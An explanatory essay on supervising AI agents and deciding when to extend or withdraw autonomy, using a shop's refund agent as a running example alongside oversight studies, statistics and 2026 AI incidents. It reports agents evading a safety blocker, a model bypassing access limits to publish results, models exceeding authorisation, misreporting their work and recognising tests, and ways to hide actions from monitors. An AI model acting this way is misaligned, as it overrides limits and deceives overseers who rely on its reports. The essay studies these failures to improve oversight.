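In an early experiment, reported in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep a reinforcement learner safe from its first action onward. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. For each of three Atari games, they chose one kind of catastrophe that a person could avert at the last moment.

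For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame as an AI agent played a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over supervision, and the game ran at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise, the agents learned to play well without causing any. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. Agents that were penalised but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden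 move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A shop that keeps training its agent should therefore keep its blocks in place after the agent stops triggering them.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

time per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. It took so little time because the agent was new to the game and often tried the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid the move, it tried it only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

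The same calculation applies to a refund desk. Suppose one request in 1,000 is privacy-sensitive and the agent tries to disclose something in half of those. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each request would need nearly 670 hours to collect 120 attempted disclosures. If every request were staged to be privacy-sensitive, the clerk would need 40 minutes. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested seeking out catastrophes to reduce the human time required.

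### Takeovers and learning from attempts

Current robot systems combine human takeovers with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*₀.₆*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After broad training on many robots and tasks, it learned each new job as follows:

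1. The developers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the job.
2. The robot attempted the job, and people labelled each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert took over by remote control to correct mistakes.
3. A second network learned from these attempts to predict how many steps remained until success.
4. The developers used these predictions to mark each action as positive or negative, depending on how much it improved the robot's prospects. They trained the model on all the actions with their marks, then asked it for positive actions when it worked.

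Learning from practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with human takeovers in each of two rounds. Its output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised output by 50%.

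These figures measure task success, but in one experiment, changing the definition of success was enough to change how the robot did the job. The robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, so the developers counted only shirts with the collar facing up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The shop should therefore label any conversation that contains a disclosure as a failure, even if the agent settled the claim.

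Amin and colleagues marked every human correction as positive, assuming that experts correct well. They acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts do it inconsistently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied this by having eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants' corrections were further from the best action than their ordinary demonstrations were. The participants also tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action.

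If clerks behave the same way, they will step in when a conversation keeps repeating itself but may not notice when the agent promptly gives a stranger an address. A written instruction to watch for disclosures might help, though the study did not test this.

Researchers have found ways for AI systems to learn from imperfect human takeovers. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the action just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0. For example, if a driver slams on the brakes before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position, not to brake hard. In their experiments, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the person's corrective actions a bonus, but keep it from spreading to earlier steps because the robot might otherwise learn to get into trouble. Their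 method raised success rates by 10–50% over competing methods.

An agent that learns to avoid takeovers gets the same reward for a breach of norms that nobody notices as for good conduct. In Road Runner, an agent learned that dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level for more points. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned that it could die at the very top of the screen without being blocked. A refund agent could similarly learn to phrase disclosures in ways that clerks overlook.

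Other systems automate part of the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a system to detect when a robot is stuck and help it recover. On five real tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6% compared with a method that relied on a person to intervene. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person take over as a safety backstop.

Companies already use takeovers in paid work. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), its partner Ultra reports that a robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses data from the takeovers to improve the next model. These are the companies' own figures, and they do not measure how many mistakes the remote staff missed.

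### How closely people supervise

People tend to check a system less carefully once it is usually right, a tendency called automation complacency. Approval fatigue has a similar effect but comes from having to approve too many things. At a 1% error rate, only about two of the 200 replies a clerk reviews each day will need changes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before it changes files or runs commands, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it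 starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

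Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they dislike. Programmers can also test code before they use it, but a clerk can't test whether a disclosure was harmless.

An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent did something wrong. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. A developer who treated every interruption as a penalty would punish a lot of acceptable work. The shop should ask clerks to record why they stepped in, perhaps by choosing from a short list.

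Approval is also common when people do review each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and describes approval fatigue as a known problem. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of the requests if 93% of them were reasonable.

One response is to require human approval for fewer actions. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without approval. Another model checks riskier actions, and the agent has to stop and involve the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

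This system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A similar model at a refund desk might accept the husband's assurance that his wife wouldn't mind. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

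### Measuring what reviewers miss

To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, the shop can write replies with known mistakes and mix them in with the agent's. The software must prevent these replies from going out even if a clerk approves them.

Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors and corrects 0.5% of the agent's real replies. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, then

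true error rate = correction rate / detection rate = 0.5% / 0.5 = 1%.

So for every error the reviewer corrects, another one reaches a customer.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. That range puts the true error rate between 0.7% and 1.8%. The correction rate is also uncertain, and if it comes from 10 corrections in 2,000 replies, the combined interval is roughly 0.5% to 2.1%. If the reviewer caught 50 of 100 planted errors instead, the uncertainty in detection alone would put the true error rate between 0.8% and 1.3%.

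An average catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose ten of the planted replies contained a wrong amount and ten approved a refund for normal wear. The reviewer caught nine of the wrong amounts, which were visible on the approval screen, but only one case of wear, because seeing it required opening the photograph. If the reviewer's ten corrections to real replies were also nine wrong amounts and one case of wear, dividing by the catch rates gives estimated totals of 9/0.9 = 10 wrong amounts and 1/0.1 = 10 cases of wear. By this estimate, wear accounts for half of the real errors but only a tenth of the corrections. The estimates are rough with so few cases, but they give the shop a reason to put the photograph on the approval screen.

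Reviewers may also recognise planted replies by their style, so it helps to base them on actual mistakes the agent has made. If the true error rate is 1%, planting 20 errors among 2,000 replies doubles the number of errors, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. When counting corrections, the shop should leave out edits that only change the wording, since these would inflate the estimated error rate.

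### Approvals and edits as training data

When a clerk approves the agent's draft reply, the reply becomes a demonstration. When the clerk edits the draft, the edited version becomes a demonstration, and the two versions also form a comparison because the clerk preferred the edited one. If the clerk blocks an action without replacing it, the agent learns that the action was wrong but not what to do instead.

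Careless and careful approvals look the same in this data. Suppose 20 customers send photographs of worn-out heels, and the agent wrongly proposes refunds for 10 of them. If the reviewer catches nine of these mistakes, one wrong refund remains among the 20 training examples, and a retrained agent that reproduces these proportions would grant 5% of such claims. If the reviewer catches only one, nine remain, and the retrained agent would grant 45%.

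If the careless reviewer also changes one of the ten correct refusals into a refund, perhaps because the customer sounds upset, the data will contain ten refunds and ten refusals. Retraining would then leave the agent's behavior unchanged, however many times the shop repeated it. The agent would appear to have a clerk's approval for treating wear as a fault, and a later reviewer checking past decisions might start to agree with it.

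Checking the labels before training can be worth the effort. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A shop can't recheck every approval, but it can check for the kinds of error its reviewers miss most often. A second clerk could decide all the claims about wear without seeing the first decision, and the shop could train only on those where the clerks agree or a manager has settled their disagreement. It should also leave out approvals that a clerk gave without opening the photograph.

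## Deciding when to extend or withdraw autonomy

After the agent has practiced under supervision for a few months, clerks at the refund desk might rarely change its drafts. The shop then has to decide which actions the agent can take without approval, how much evidence to require first, and what would justify withdrawing that permission.

### Grading by role, by task and by possible harm

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by what its user still does. The table applies these levels to the refund desk.

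| Level | User's role | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the claim and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of the order. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide up the claim, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or an action needs approval. |
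| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene. |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. A more capable model therefore doesn't by itself justify more autonomy.

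The difference in risk between levels can also be smaller than it looks. A level 4 agent that needs only a quick approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. The test measures task success, so for breaches to affect the level, the shop would have to score each one as a failed task.

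Other scales grade autonomy by task. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a single automated task, through a range of tasks, to all tasks without oversight. It would suit a shop that wants to start with refunds for damaged goods and add refunds for wrong sizes later. But the number of tasks is a poor guide to danger, because an agent whose only task is sending delivery updates could disclose an address every time.

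The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts a company's own agents by risk. It uses Feng and colleagues' levels to describe the agents' autonomy and requires stricter controls at higher levels. For the refund agent, the possible harm depends mainly on how much money is involved and whether the shop can undo the action.

The shop needs all of these gradings to describe a permission properly. For example, it might let the agent refund up to £50 for damaged goods and contact a clerk only when stuck, because a wrong payment of that size does little harm.

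### How medicine entrusts work to trainees

Hospitals make similar decisions about trainees. An entrustable professional activity is a unit of clinical work, such as taking a patient's history, that a supervisor can observe and then trust a trainee to do. A trainee may work alone on one activity and under close supervision on another. Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018), in *When to trust our learners?*, report that clinical training programmes increasingly use these activities to assess trainees.

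*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes how radiation technologists in Taiwan gain autonomy in stages. Trainees first observe, then work alongside a supervisor, then work alone while the supervisor stands by. Later, the supervisor checks everything they did, then only the key items, and finally the key items only when needed. Trainees who pass these stages can work independently and, at the highest level, teach. The shop could also use partial checks as a stage between approving every reply and approving none, with a clerk checking only the refund amount and the recipient's identity.

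Supervision also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student who takes the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might stay out of the room and judge from the student's report afterwards, but might reconsider for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The student's task is the same, but a mistake could be much more serious. Similarly, a £40 refund might need a clerk if the customer has just changed the bank details on the account.

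Medicine hasn't settled how to make these decisions. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* found no gold standard for when to entrust a task, and its checklist does not give a clear threshold between levels of supervision. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors mostly chose indirect supervision for students whose skills they rated as competent or nearly so, and no supervision for those they rated as advanced or nearly so. The pattern was clearer for activities that students practised often. However, the study compares supervisors' decisions with their ratings of students' skills, so it does not show whether patients were safe.

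Extending trust one task at a time and supervising riskier cases more closely both transfer well to AI. Trusting an individual based on past performance transfers less well, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while a medical student who takes careful patient histories in March will probably still do so in April.

### The Digital Apprentice

The scales above describe levels of autonomy but not when an agent should move between them. Weber and Taneja set conditions for these moves in their Digital Apprentice, which assigns a tier to each skill separately.

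| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Watches people work and produces nothing | Works as usual |
| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts for one skill | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for use | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

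Moving from watching to drafting requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. For the later promotions, the system groups the agent's outputs for a skill into consecutive windows of equal size. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Promotion after window t has these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
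- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
- If there is a validated way to score quality, a large enough share of the window's outputs reach a minimum score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

Demotion needs no authorisation. The system moves a skill down when its correction rate rises above a second limit, or when unfamiliar requests make the agent too uncertain. The agent then has to meet every condition again, including getting a new authorisation, before the skill can move back up. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some of the clerks' time, while a late one can harm customers.

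Weber and Taneja would also base the response to a decline on its cause. If the agent has got worse, they would restore an earlier version and review its work more often. If the professional's own methods have changed, they would collect new examples, and if the scoring criteria have changed, they would revise them and recalculate the old scores. At the refund desk, new terms in January could lead clerks to correct replies that would have been right in December. The agent should lose its permission here too, but restoring December's version would not help.

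Weber and Taneja, who work for Pheo, a company in this field, leave most of the thresholds for others to set. Their pilot used 40 to 60 model-scored prompts per arm and tested only whether their methods raised quality scores, not whether promoting an agent under these conditions is safe. In one case, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and switching to a different way of generating answers restored it.

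### One promotion decision

Suppose the shop is deciding whether to let its agent pay refunds of up to £50 for damaged goods without approval. It measures corrections over windows of 200 outputs and allows a correction rate of at most 2%. Clerks corrected 12 outputs in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4 in the next three. The latest rate is 2%, compared with 6% three windows earlier, so the agent meets both conditions on corrections. The shop also requires 95% of outputs to reach a quality score of 0.8. In the latest window 192 of the 200 did (96%), so the agent now needs only the manager's authorisation.

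The manager should first read the four corrections, because the correction rate counts a spelling mistake the same as a disclosure of private information. Suppose three of the outputs had slightly wrong amounts, and the fourth told a caller when her neighbour's parcel would arrive. The shop can correct the amounts but can't undo the disclosure. The manager could therefore treat payments and messages as separate skills, letting the agent make payments alone but still requiring approval for its messages.

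She should also consider how uncertain the 2% is. Four corrections in 200 outputs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5% for the long-run correction rate, and clerks will have missed some errors. The agent also gets another chance with each new window. If its long-run correction rate were 4%, it would have a 9.5% chance of meeting the 2% limit in any one window, but a 63% chance of meeting it at least once in ten. Requiring two good windows in a row would help, since the same agent would have only a 0.9% chance of meeting the limit in both windows of any given pair.

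The requirement that the agent improve works poorly for an agent that is already good. If its correction rate stays at 2%, the latest window will look better than the one three windows earlier about 43% of the time, by chance. An agent with no corrections in either window can't be promoted at all, because its rate can't fall any further. The shop could drop this requirement for agents whose correction rate stays well below the limit.

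After the promotion, clerks no longer see every payment, so the shop has to check a sample to keep measuring errors. Suppose clerks check 100 of every 1,000 payments, and more than five corrections in those 100 trigger a demotion. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the next sample has a 94% chance of triggering the demotion. By then, about 100 customers will have received the wrong amount. If the clerks notice only half of the errors, the chance falls to 38%.

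### How much evidence a clean record provides

For rare and serious breaches, the shop may see no failures at all. If each case independently fails with probability p, the probability of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 470 cases in total, with no second failure, to get it back to 1%.

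The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 clean reviews support a limit of 1% on the rate of noticed failures, but only about 2% on the actual failure rate. The shop would need 600 clean reviews to support a 1% limit on the actual rate.

Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the shop makes 300 test cases by rewording each of 30 requests ten times, and the agent always treats the ten versions alike, the shop has only 30 independent cases, so the upper limit is nearly 10%.

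Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on the harm. Suppose checking an action costs c, an error costs L, and clerks catch a share d of errors. Checking prevents an average loss of pdL per action, so it costs more than it saves when

p < c / (dL).

If a check takes 30 seconds of a clerk's time at £15 an hour, c is 12.5p. If a wrong refund costs the shop £30 and clerks catch half of them, the threshold is 0.125 / (0.5 × 30), or about 0.8%. About 360 cases without a failure would support an upper limit that low on the rate of wrong refunds, or 720 if the evidence comes from the same clerks, since they miss half the errors.

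Suppose the shop values the harm of disclosing a customer's address at £5,000. The threshold for messages that might disclose one is then one disclosure in 20,000 (0.005%), and the shop would need 60,000 clean messages. A shop may reasonably refuse to put a price on a breach of privacy. Even so, the example shows that a few months of good conduct can justify letting the agent pay small refunds, while letting it write to customers unsupervised requires a much longer record.

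Staged requests can greatly reduce the number of cases the shop needs. If one message in 1,000 answers a privacy-sensitive request, and the agent never discloses anything in the others, a rate of one disclosure in 20,000 messages means that it discloses something in 5% of its answers to sensitive requests. The shop needs about 60 staged requests with no disclosures to support that limit, provided that they resemble real ones and the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

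### Why the limit lapses

These limits apply to one model doing a particular mix of tasks with particular permissions. If the model, mix of tasks or permissions change, the old record may no longer describe the agent.

The mix of tasks can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.5% of ordinary claims and 10% of claims involving gift cards. If gift cards make up 1% of claims, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. After Christmas, they might make up 30%, and the rate would then be

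0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.35%.

The agent would be exactly as good as before, but the shop would see more than five times as many failures.

A new model is a new policy, even if the supplier keeps the old name. It may do better on average and still fail on requests that the old model handled well. New permissions also allow new kinds of failure. An agent that can only read orders can't redirect a parcel, so its clean record is no evidence that it would redirect parcels correctly once it can edit addresses.

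Promotion also changes the conditions under which the evidence was gathered, because clerks no longer correct the agent's mistakes before customers respond to them. The shop could let the agent handle a tenth of suitable claims at first and have clerks check each one afterwards.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer changed any of these, the certificate would be invalid until the body had tested the agent again, though a minor change could get a quicker review. A shop could do something similar internally by requiring human approval for a skill again after each change, until the agent passes a fixed set of staged cases.

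OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September and had to add a similar warning about its own tests six days later. In the revised alignment section, it said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

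### Removing the safety driver

Automated driving has had graded autonomy for longer. The widely used SAE scale defines its levels by the person's role and the conditions in which the system may drive. At level 2, the person must watch the road continuously, while at level 3 they must take over when asked. A level 4 car needs no one to take over, but it drives itself only within set limits, such as certain streets or weather. A level 5 car has no such limits.

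California has separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering a service to the public. A company can lose one permit and keep another. In October 2023, after a serious crash involving a pedestrian, the state suspended the permits that let Cruise operate robotaxis without a driver, but still allowed the company to test with safety drivers.

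In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a safety driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. This is much better evidence than a count of how rarely safety drivers intervened, because the cars were operating without them. But Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the results apply only to the software and places it covered.

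Even that distance provides little evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in road crashes per 100 million vehicle miles. By the same calculation as for the refund agent, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

Crash rates also don't show whether a car follows the rules of the road. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The company's crash figures were good even though its cars broke this norm, so a regulator should count violations separately from crashes.

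### Restricting a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew permission from a model that its staff were using. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it bypassed limits on outside access and published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only within the company.

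Pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. Many of OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, and the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

After pausing access, OpenAI made these changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on.
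- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

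This is a good example of withdrawing autonomy and then partly restoring it. The early use was limited and monitored, so staff found the failures before the model had wider access. The evidence for restoring access is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts and tested the safeguards by replaying the same incidents that had prompted them. A shop that had just fixed how its agent handles requests from spouses should also test it on requests from landlords and employers.

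A separate incident in September shows why software should be able to demote an agent without waiting for a person. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a research model gained unauthorized internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In that time, a refund agent that settles 100 claims an hour would settle about 250 more. If the software removed the agent's permission at the first alert, the shop could investigate without adding to the damage.

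OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, without internet access for the models. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

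### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done, and it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did.

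The model had these faults even though it performed tasks better. Mint reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between greater persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. A test that measured only completed tasks would have counted the persistence entirely in the model's favour. The decision also shows why a permission should not pass automatically to a new version. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version did not meet the company's standard.

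OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as intended for complex professional projects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He argues that similar scores on these tests are a setback, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

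The omissions matter because inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. A supervisor who no longer approves each action depends more on what the agent reports afterwards. If the refund agent writes "all claims settled" after the payment system has rejected three refunds, a clerk who reads only that summary will see no reason to intervene. The shop should compare the agent's reports with the payment system's records and treat a false report as a reason for demotion even when the refunds were correct.
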